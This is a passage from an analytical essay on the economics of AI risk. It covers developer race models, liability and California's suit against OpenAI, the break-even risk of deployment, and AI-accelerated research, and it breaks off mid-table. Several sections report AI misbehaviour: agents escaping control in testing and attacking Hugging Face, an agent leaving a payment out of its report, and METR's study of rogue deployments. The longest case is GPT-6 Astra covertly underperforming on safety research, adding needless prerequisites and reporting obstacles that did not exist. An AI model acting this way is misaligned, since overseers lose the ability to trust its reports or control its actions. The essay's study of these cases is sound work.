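Developers can also impose losses on each other. Suppose developers A and B compete for a $100 billion prize, and each can be careful or rush. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it wins 80 per cent of the time. Each developer that rushes adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, which would cost each of them $100 billion. The table shows A's expected payoff and then B's, in billions of dollars.

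| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| **A rushes** | 70, 10 | 30, 30 |

A gains 20 billion by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and expect 30 billion each, although they could have had 50 billion each if neither had rushed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the disaster also cost outsiders 1,000 billion, the developers' payoffs in the table would not change, but two rushing developers would impose an expected cost of 200 billion on outsiders to earn 60 billion between them.

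The developers would stop rushing only if the loss to each of them exceeded 300 billion. Between 250 and 300 billion, both rush even though both expect to lose money. At 280 billion, for example, each expects to lose 6 billion if both rush, but a developer that was careful while the other rushed would expect to lose 8 billion. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar "suicide region" in a more elaborate model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

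*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

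Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the cost balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

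or complete safety if *μ* is at least *en*. The next table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *μ* = 1. "Public" means that every team knows every team's capability.

| Chance of disaster | *e* = 1, no information | *e* = 1, public | *e* = 0.5, no information | *e* = 0.5, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them make the race more dangerous here. So does knowing how capable rivals' systems are, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a strong reason to cut precautions. That would be a reason not to require developers to publish how capable their systems are.

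A race that lasts years may favour openness, however. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can keep adjusting their speed and that share a risk of disaster whenever their systems are ahead of available safety methods. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which builds on this work, notes that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. The two results are compatible, since knowing a rival's position may tempt a firm to hurry in a single contest but helps it check whether the rival is keeping an agreement.

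In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) consider firms that must divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect to lose by achieving AGI. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes a disaster more likely on one side of this threshold and less likely on the other.

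None of these models measures how strong the pressure is in practice. They assume that safety slows a developer down and that being first brings a large advantage. These assumptions may fit a race to AGI better than the market for coding agents, where several developers sell similar products and a public failure can drive customers away. OpenAI also paused training its most capable models in September, which neither developer in the payoff table would do, so developers are evidently under more kinds of pressure than the game includes.

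### The marginal-risk argument

A developer worried about a release may decide that withholding it would achieve nothing. According to the marginal-risk argument, a release adds little danger because comparable systems are already available. Some companies' safety policies allow for this argument. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes a similar defence of the race to AGI, that competitors will build it if we don't.

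Suppose five developers offer models that could each help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. With *k* models available, the chance of an attack is 5 per cent × (1 − 0.5ᵏ). The first model raises it from zero to 2.5 per cent and the second to 3.75 per cent. Each new model adds less, because attackers could already get most of what it offers. With all five the chance is 4.84 per cent, and removing any one of them lowers it to 4.69 per cent.

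Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its own model adds only 0.16 percentage points of risk. The five figures sum to 0.78 points, about a sixth of the 4.84 points that the models create together. A developer that cannot influence the others is right to use 0.16 points, but a regulator who can set one rule for all five should use 4.84.

The smaller figure also assumes that the other developers would act the same whatever this one did. If one developer's restraint would persuade two others to hold back, it lowers the chance from 4.84 to 3.75 per cent, so the developer's added risk is 1.09 points. The order of releases matters too, because the first developer added 2.5 points with a release that all the others could then use to justify their own.

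The argument works less well for misbehaviour than for misuse, because an attacker may need only one capable model, while every agent at work can cause incidents. If the bookkeeping company switched from one developer's agent to another with the same incident rate, outsiders' expected losses would stay at 900,000 dollars a year. But if it gave the agent work that employees would otherwise have done, the losses would be new, no matter how many similar agents were on sale. A developer that relies on the argument therefore has to show that its agents would replace a rival's agents rather than add to them.

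### Liability and California's suit against OpenAI

If the bookkeeping company had to repay outsiders in full, its costs and benefits would match society's, and it would buy the extra backup system. But outsiders may not find out what caused their loss, or may not think it worth suing. The system pays for itself only if the company expects to repay at least half of what outsiders lose.

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) argues that existing liability law can mostly cope with harm caused by AI agents. It holds that agents are much like other products and that courts have dealt with uncertain causes before, as in medical malpractice cases where it is unclear whether better treatment would have saved the patient from lasting harm. Herbosch recommends specific changes, such as treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, and sees no need for a new body of law. One remaining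 difficulty is that some benefits of agents go to outsiders. A firm whose agent improves free software cannot charge everyone who uses it, so if the firm has to pay for all the harm, it may do less of this work than would be best for society. Herbosch's analysis covers existing and foreseeable systems but not AGI.

Liability is weakest against the largest losses. In the two-developer game, making each developer pay half of the outsiders' 1,000 billion loss would raise its own loss to 600 billion, and neither would rush. But if each owned only 150 billion, no court could make it lose more than that, and both would still rush. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, however, finds that well-designed liability could deter unsafe AGI even when the risk is existential. Such liability would have to cost developers something before the disaster, because there may be nobody left to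 sue afterwards.

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, in a test of how far existing law reaches. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

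California makes two claims against OpenAI, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about safety and letting agents enter other people's systems. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. To support the second claim, California argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This in effect asks a judge to weigh the benefits against the harm to others.

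The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that Bonta's office describes the attack as one of at least 80 cyber incidents. That wording may overstate the evidence, since nobody has confirmed 80 separate attacks. International Business Times UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI itself told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesperson, quoted in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), points to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack. OpenAI has a fair point about competition, because an order against one developer could help rivals that take the same risks, but its reply does not address the claim that its own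 testing was careless. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Of the remedies California is seeking from OpenAI, the fines may matter least. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would pay $200,000 each, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Those measures would directly reduce future losses to others, whereas the fines alone would not compensate Hugging Face for anything it lost.

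### Insurance, charges and agreements

Governments could require deployers to insure against outsiders' losses. The bookkeeping company's insurer would expect to pay outsiders 900,000 dollars a year without review and 171,000 dollars with selective review. If the insurer could verify the review, it could offer a discount of up to 729,000 dollars for a precaution that costs 40,000. If it could not, it would charge careful and careless firms the same, which would remove the incentive to review. Compulsory insurance also pays outsiders when a deployer goes bankrupt, up to the policy's limit, but it cannot cover losses from a shared fault that bankrupts the insurers as well.

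A charge on AI capacity is easier to collect than a charge on harm, because a government can measure computing capacity more easily. In Pinter's two-sector example, a small charge raises welfare if it falls on the sector with heavy diversion, but lowers it if it falls on the other sector. Applying the same charge to both sectors raises welfare in all 27 versions of the example, but the gain can be tiny. In one calculation, it equals a 0.047 per cent rise in consumption.

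Such a charge also gives firms little reason to use their agents more carefully. If the government charged the bookkeeping company 9 dollars per agent task, it would raise 900,000 dollars a year, equal to the external cost when the company reviews none of the agents' work. The company would owe the same amount whether or not it reviewed that work. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from capacity to checking agents' work can raise welfare. This suggests that a charge would do more good if firms could reduce it by showing that they check.

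Charges and liability do not remove the advantage of being first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates the pressure to race into impatience for profits, disregard for harm to others, and competition between developers. Developers could reduce this competition by agreeing to slow down together. In the two-developer game, an agreement to be careful would raise each developer's payoff from $30 billion to $50 billion. But either could then get $70 billion by cheating, so each would need a way to check on the other. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk of disaster is low, the firms cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown once they are level. Cooperation would be easier if the firms took losses to society into account.

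Mergers could also weaken competition between developers, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances. But fewer developers would each have more power. The Los Angeles Times quotes an article in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue that a safer future is one where power is broadly distributed. Their company wants to release its systems widely, so they have an interest in saying this, but the race models omit the danger of concentrated power.

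An agreement may also fail because of a rival who has not joined it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could cap the monthly chance of losing control of AI without letting such a rival overtake. In Gan's scenario the rival needs about a year to catch up, so a stage of development that would take 18 months at full speed may take at most 30. Meeting the cap requires at least 17.2 months of safety research, even if the developer devotes all its computing power to it. The developer can therefore meet both limits only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. The scenario's main figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They include a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which many people would dispute. Nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety,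 so a government that negotiated a year's delay would not know beforehand whether a year was enough.

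## How deploying today's agents can change the risk from later ones

Gan's scenario for a regulator puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent if AI development runs at full speed. Someone who believed even a tenth of that figure might conclude that nobody should be using agents to manage holiday bookings. The argument would go like this:

1. AI systems much more capable than today's may cause a catastrophe, for example by escaping human control for good.
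2. The loss would be so large that even a small chance of it outweighs ordinary economic gains.
3. Deploying today's agents helps to bring those later systems about.
4. Therefore the danger from later systems outweighs the gains from today's agents, and nobody should deploy them.

The first three statements could all be true and the conclusion still false. The first two concern the total risk, which is the whole probability of a catastrophe. The third says that deployment has some effect on that probability, but not how much. If a catastrophe is almost as likely without the deployment, refusing to deploy gives up the gains and prevents almost nothing. The decision has to answer only for its added risk:

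added risk = P(catastrophe with deployment) − P(catastrophe without it)

This difference is negative if deployment makes a catastrophe less likely.

### The break-even risk

Suppose that current agents yield a net benefit of 200 billion dollars a year worldwide, and that a global catastrophe would be a loss of 8,000 trillion dollars, or a million dollars for each of 8 billion people. Both figures are illustrations, and people disagree about whether a catastrophe should have a price at all. A year of deployment then breaks even at an added risk of

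200 billion / 8,000 trillion = 1 in 40,000

or 0.0025 percentage points. If the total risk without deployment is 1 per cent, deployment is worthwhile as long as it keeps the total below 1.0025 per cent. If the total is 50 per cent, the limit is 50.0025 per cent.

The total risk can still affect the answer indirectly, because it may affect how much risk deployment adds. Suppose deployment leaves a little less time for precautions and so raises the total by a thousandth of its value. If the total is 1 per cent, deployment adds 1 in 100,000, which is below the break-even point. If the total is 10 per cent, it adds 1 in 10,000, which is four times the break-even point. But someone certain that a catastrophe will happen whatever anyone does has no reason on these grounds to give up a useful agent, because deployment cannot add to the risk.

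Being small does not excuse a firm from weighing the risk it adds. If the holiday-home company's agent is worth 30,000 dollars a year, its break-even added risk is about 1 in 270 billion. If risk rises in proportion to use, the company's share of the risk is as small as its share of the benefit, so comparing the two gives the same result for the company as for the world.

Nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe to within the break-even figure of 1 in 40,000. If using agents changed that chance by a tenth of a percentage point in either direction, the change would be 40 times the break-even figure. Because the loss would be so large, whether using agents raises or lowers the overall risk matters much more to the decision than whether they yield $100 billion or $400 billion.

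### Revenue that pays for stronger models

Customers' payments help fund later models, although developers would raise some of that money without them. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic was planning what could be the largest initial public offering ever. A developer can therefore raise money based on expected sales as well as current ones, though investors probably expect future sales partly because customers are already buying.

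Serving customers also uses chips that could otherwise train new models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Extra customers can slow capability research in the short run, but their payments later buy more chips and speed it up. Gan reports that one leading developer's accounts for 2026 show at least 73 per cent of its computing spending going to uses other than serving paying customers.

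More computing power speeds up research less than proportionally. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of computing power, so halving the power slows research to 71 per cent of its previous pace. In the scenario, the last stage of development takes 18 months and computing power doubles every six months. On these figures, a developer with a fifth less computing power for capability research throughout would finish only a little over a month later.

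Finishing later makes people safer only if the extra time removes more risk than it adds. Gan distinguishes the risk that builds up each month a capable model is in use from the risk of each step up in capability. Suppose the steps carry 6 percentage points of risk and each of 20 months of use adds 0.2 points, for a total of 10. Taking ten months longer would raise the total to 12, so the delay would reduce the risk only if safety research in those months cut all the risks by more than a sixth. Cutting them by a quarter, for example, would bring the total down to 9.

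The effect also depends on what the developer would otherwise do with the chips. In Gan's main calculation, customers give up the equivalent of about two months of average service, and the developer uses the freed computing power for safety research, mostly early on. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent with a lower starting estimate. Compared with this scenario, serving customers in full would add far more than 1 in 40,000 to the risk. But the scenario rests on judgements about risk, and a developer that lost customers might use the spare chips to train a stronger model.

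### Agents that do AI research

Developers also use agents to build their next models. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a wider range of about 1.3 to 3, which allows for other uncertainties.

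METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of it to AI, but stressed that this figure was uncertain. If these figures are taken literally, Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old pace, and would have progressed at about 1.18 times that pace without AI. On that basis, AI added some eight or nine months of old-pace progress in a year. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without people.

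The Indian Express wrote that staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, while pace rose 1.9-fold. METR found the same gap between perceived speed and results among other technical workers.

Anthropic's assessment of whether it had met a threshold in its safety policy changed within three months. The threshold is twice the normal pace, or two years of ordinary progress in one, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase and the trend likely to continue. In August the company reported a less than twofold acceleration. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the August report and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November Anthropic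 told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster. That danger is real, but withholding the evidence means the public has to take the most important forecasts on trust.

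OpenAI aims to build an AI that can work as a researcher by March 2028. Citing OpenAI's safety document, thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model the company has released to customers that it rates "High" for AI self-improvement under its safety framework.

AI could improve faster than people learn to control it. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, who imagines developers running thousands or millions of copies of a system as good as a top human scientist. Partly automating research can add risk well before that. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report, partly for overlooking the chance that AI would greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

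This channel depends mainly on internal deployment. Most of Anthropic's acceleration came from models that had not been released, so the holiday-home company would not have slowed it by refusing to use an agent, except by withholding its small payment. But a developer can restrict research use without taking anything away from customers. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account but one that quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company now keeps any new model that advances the frontier out of research on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work.

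That exemption makes sense because agents can speed up safety research too. If they doubled the pace of both safety and capability research, as much safety work would precede each new capability as before, though society would have less time to adapt. The added risk grows if agents are better at capability research than at safety research, or more willing to do it.

### Dependence

A firm that uses agents for years may lose the staff who could do the work without them. If every firm does this, withdrawing agents could cost society much more than it gained by adopting them. Suppose the cost of a year without agents rises from 200 billion to a trillion dollars. On the earlier valuation, continued use would then seem worthwhile to a government up to an added risk of 1 in 8,000, five times the previous limit.

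The risk that dependence adds can be estimated by multiplying three probabilities. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that agents become dangerous enough to justify withdrawal, a 10 per cent chance that dependence would prevent it, and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if they stay in use. The added risk is then 1 in 5,000, or eight times the break-even figure for a year. It would be the same if the chance of dependence preventing withdrawal were 1 per cent and the chance of catastrophe from continued use were 10 per cent.

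There is little evidence on how dependent people become on AI agents. Some programmers stayed out of METR's second trial to avoid working without AI, which suggests that habits form quickly. AI developers have still been able to withdraw systems so far. An OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi said that the company took down a well-loved internal system for more testing, even though this slowed the company's work. Withdrawing an agent from millions of paying customers would be harder, especially if rivals still offered one.

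### Knowledge, defence and warning

Deployment can also reduce the risk, because people learn from it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It gave up less easily, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the October release and planned to investigate the cause. Engineers can apply what they learn to later models, which will probably have the same conflict between persistence and restraint.

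But OpenAI learned this in internal tests, without releasing the model. Experience with customers counts in the risk calculation only where it reveals something that testing and limited internal use would have missed. Deployers learned from the PocketOS deletion about the risks of overly broad credentials and backups stored in the wrong place. Those lessons will help protect other databases, but may help less against a system that can deliberately get around controls.

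Agents can also help protect against other agents. Zinner describes a plan in Anthropic's safety policy to record critical development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI systems. This lowers the risk if the monitoring is reliable and attackers do not gain more from the same abilities than defenders do. A developer could use agents this way internally without selling them.

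Incidents involving today's agents can warn the public before the stakes are higher. The Indian Express presents Amodei's call for an industry-wide slowdown as a response to the hacking incidents of 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. If a warning led to controls that lowered the total risk from 10 to 9.9 per cent, it would be worth 40 times the break-even amount. However, it is hard to know which precautions resulted from incidents. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks. The attack on Hugging Face came from a test, so the public would have had that warning even if OpenAI had sold no agents.

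A small change in one estimate can determine whether deployment raises or lowers the total risk. Suppose revenue adds 0.10 percentage points of risk and dependence adds 0.02, while knowledge removes 0.06 and warnings remove 0.05. Deployment then adds 0.01 points, four times the break-even figure. If knowledge removed 0.08 points instead, deployment would lower the risk by 0.01 points. Nobody has measured any of these quantities well enough to choose between the two results.

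I therefore think it is uncertain whether external deployment raises or lowers the risk from later agents. The case that internal use in capability research adds risk is stronger, because agents have a measured effect on the pace of that research and developers could get much of the same knowledge from narrower use. But it still depends on safety work failing to keep up.

### Misbehaviour as evidence

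An incident can cause harm and also change what people should expect from later systems. The size of the loss is a poor guide to how much those expectations should change. The cryptocurrency payment that OpenAI's agent left out of its report cost nobody anything, but people may learn a good deal from the incident about how later agents will behave. They can probably learn little about later systems from the accidental deletion of 48,218 files, even though that loss was large.

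Bayes' rule gives a way to update. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that today's training methods will make later systems dangerously disobedient. An agent then misbehaves in a way that would have an 80 per cent chance of occurring if this hypothesis were true and a 40 per cent chance if it were false. The new probability is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46 per cent

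The evidence is only twice as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, so it should shift the person's view without settling the question. If the agent had behaved well, the probability would have fallen to 12.5 per cent on the same figures. Anyone who raises their estimate of the risk after incidents must also lower it when there are none, at least when someone was looking properly.

This can change the decision about deployment even if the incident did no harm. Suppose deployment adds 1 in 15,000 to the chance of catastrophe if the hypothesis is true, and nothing if it is false. The expected added risk is 1 in 50,000 before the incident, so deployment passes the break-even test, but 1 in 32,500 afterwards, so it fails. The incident gave people reason to raise their estimate of this added risk, but did not cause it.

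Repeated incidents are usually weaker evidence than they seem. A second independent incident of the same kind would raise the probability from 46 to 63 per cent, and ten in all would raise it above 99. But if all ten came from one faulty training signal, they would be closer to a single piece of evidence. The cases in METR's incident catalogue therefore cannot each count as separate evidence until someone works out how they are related.

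### Early signs or engineering faults

People disagree mainly about the two likelihoods in the example, 80 and 40 per cent. Those who think small incidents are early signs of large ones point out that the same behaviour would be dangerous in a stronger system. An agent that gets around an obstacle and hides what it did can cause only limited damage if it is easy to stop, but a more capable agent with the same tendency would have more ways to succeed.

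Some results fit this view. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in simulated tests by AISI, successive OpenAI models completed an attack outside their task's scope in 0, 6.3 and 29.2 per cent of runs, though the rate fell substantially when the instructions made the scope explicit. GPT-6.1 Astra likewise became more capable and less restrained at the same time. The blogger thezvi argues that developers are "sitting on a time bomb" if they patch each case without finding the underlying problem.

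The opposing view is that incidents are ordinary engineering faults, which developers find and fix as they do in other products. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, reported that special training cut the rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 per cent in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in o4-mini, in tests that covered kinds of behaviour the training had not. OpenAI says that in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many warnings for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

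These are substantial improvements, but Apollo Research still saw rare cases of serious misbehaviour after the training. More importantly, engineers normally learn from failures after which the product can still be fixed. If a fault first appears when an agent can permanently escape control, they might not get the chance to fix it.

The two views make different predictions. If these are ordinary faults, fixes should carry over to stronger models, and misbehaviour should become rarer on tasks of the same difficulty. If they are early signs of a deeper problem, new forms of misbehaviour should keep appearing as models become more capable, including some that existing checks do not catch. Astra provides some evidence for both views, since it drew fewer serious warnings in simulated everyday work but attacked more often in AISI's tests. I therefore think a ratio of about two to one is more reasonable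 than a very large one.

### GPT-6 Astra and safety research

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra had been doing worse work on safety research without telling its users. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the company first noticed the problem on 20 August, after staff complained that Astra added needless prerequisites, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project was stuck for days until they switched to another model.

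OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. It changed only names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version, nearly 40 per cent fewer than the 16 per cent it completed in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol performed essentially the same on both versions.

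Open refusals explain little of the difference. The table shows how the gap changed as OpenAI left out more and more of the runs.

| Runs included | Gap in completed items |
|---|---|
| All | 6 percentage points |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 points |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help covertly | 4.7 points |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

OpenAI also looked at its employees' everyday use of Astra. Astra decided in its written reasoning to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25 per cent of requests for safety and alignment work and 0.11 per cent of requests for capability work. The true rates are probably higher, because in the experiment most of the gap remained in runs where the reasoning stated no such decision. Ethical doubts appeared in 7.9 per cent of the reasoning on safety tasks and 2.9 per cent on capability tasks.

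OpenAI says the simplest explanation for Astra's gap is excessive caution. Safety researchers often ask a model to do things that look harmful, such as testing whether another model can be tricked. Instructing Astra to be careful made the gap 50 per cent larger, which fits this explanation. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities, trying to influence decisions about its release or strategically obstructing safety research, but could not rule out motives that did not appear in Astra's written reasoning.

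Researchers also haven't established what in training caused the gap. It grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. One automated grader gave relatively favourable scores to covert underperformance in certain tests. The gap also disappeared when researchers subtracted the changes that one training dataset had made to the model. Neither result proved that the grader or the dataset caused the gap.

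OpenAI's explanation makes the finding less sinister but does not excuse it. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher quoted by thezvi, argues that a well-behaved model would tell the user that it did not want to help. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophic risks from AI, sees the surprise as a sign that developers do not understand their models well enough to let the models improve themselves.

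The finding is only weak evidence that later systems will deliberately obstruct human control, because excessive caution would be only slightly more likely if they will than if they won't. If those likelihoods are 0.5 and 0.4, a prior probability of 30 per cent rises only to 35. The finding is stronger evidence that training can produce harmful habits that developers do not intend and monitors do not catch, whatever the motive.

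It also bears on the research channel. Suppose agents double the pace of capability research but, in line with the test scores, add only ten sixteenths as much to safety research. Safety research would then run at 1.625 times its old pace, and each new capability would arrive with about 19 per cent less safety work behind it. This is only an illustration, because items on a marking scheme do not measure research speed and OpenAI's staff could switch to another model. But it shows how excessive caution could increase the added risk even if the model had no harmful goal.

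### How far agents were from a lasting loss of control

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the broadest outside assessment of the danger agents pose now. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents could start a rogue deployment and keep it going. It considered their abilities, their inclination to try, and the chance that safeguards would fail to stop them.

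METR concluded that agents in March could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it highly robust. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an advocacy newsletter, adds that the agents lacked the strategic judgement and reliability to withstand a serious investigation. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so its finding does not describe the agents of late 2026.

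METR also described the limits of the exercise. Companies could remove private information and leave without any announcement. METR stood by its conclusions, but it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor important to them, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. That judgement is about what those models might do themselves, and it does not address how much risk their use added by helping Anthropic build stronger models sooner.

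## How much weight a chance of catastrophe should get

METR and Anthropic both call the risk low, but whether it is low enough depends on how much people could lose and how much they gain by taking it. The break-even figure of 1 in 40,000 for a year's use of agents is based on an illustrative value of a million dollars per life. Economists have a method for estimating a better figure.

### The price of a small risk

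Suppose each of 10,000 workers would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident. Together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay to reduce a small risk, not what they would accept in exchange for certain death. American government agencies use a value of about 10 million dollars when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

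The economist Charles Jones applies this figure to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He considers a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, which makes each year of life worth 250,000 dollars. That is about six times the roughly 40,000 dollars' worth of goods and services that the average American consumes in a year.

Suppose AI agents raised her consumption by 1 per cent, or 400 dollars, for one year. On these figures she should accept an added risk of death of up to 1 in 25,000 in return. If the gain lasted for the rest of her life, she should accept up to about 1 in 600. Valuing every life in the world at 10 million dollars would lower the earlier break-even risk from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 400,000. That limit would probably be too strict, because people in poorer countries have less money to spend on safety.

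### Growth against extinction

Much larger gains need a different calculation, because a person's second million dollars is worth less to them than the first. In Jones's simpler model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* of 10 per cent a year, compared with about 2 per cent in the United States historically. But each year of this growth carries a chance *δ* of killing everyone. Society can stop at any time and keep the living standard it has reached.

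Let *u*(*c*) be the well-being a person gets from a year at consumption *c*, with death counted as zero, and let *u*′(*c*) be the value of one more dollar. Another year of AI growth costs *δ* × *u*(*c*) in expected well-being and adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*). It is worth having as long as

*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u*′(*c*)) ≤ *g*/*δ*

The left side, the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption, is 6 today. If *δ* is 1 per cent, the right side is 10, so society should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If *δ* is 2 per cent, the right side is 5, and society should not start. Jones made up both values of *δ* for illustration.

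How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how fast extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number, *γ*. When a person's income doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to half if *γ* is 1, a quarter if it is 2 and an eighth if it is 3. The table shows Jones's results with *δ* at 1 per cent.

| *γ* | Consumption when society stops | Years of AI growth | Total chance of extinction |
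|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

When *γ* is above 1, well-being has an upper limit. If *γ* is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, well-being at consumption *c* is 7 − 1/*c*, so a year of life is worth 6 units now and can never be worth more than 7. Someone whose income would otherwise stay the same should therefore risk at most a 1 in 7 chance of death to become infinitely rich. Jones's second model also includes ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year, which would provide half of that gain without AI. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 in 14, or about 7 per cent.

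### If AI also lengthens lives

The second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. In this model, AI can also cut the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The next table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
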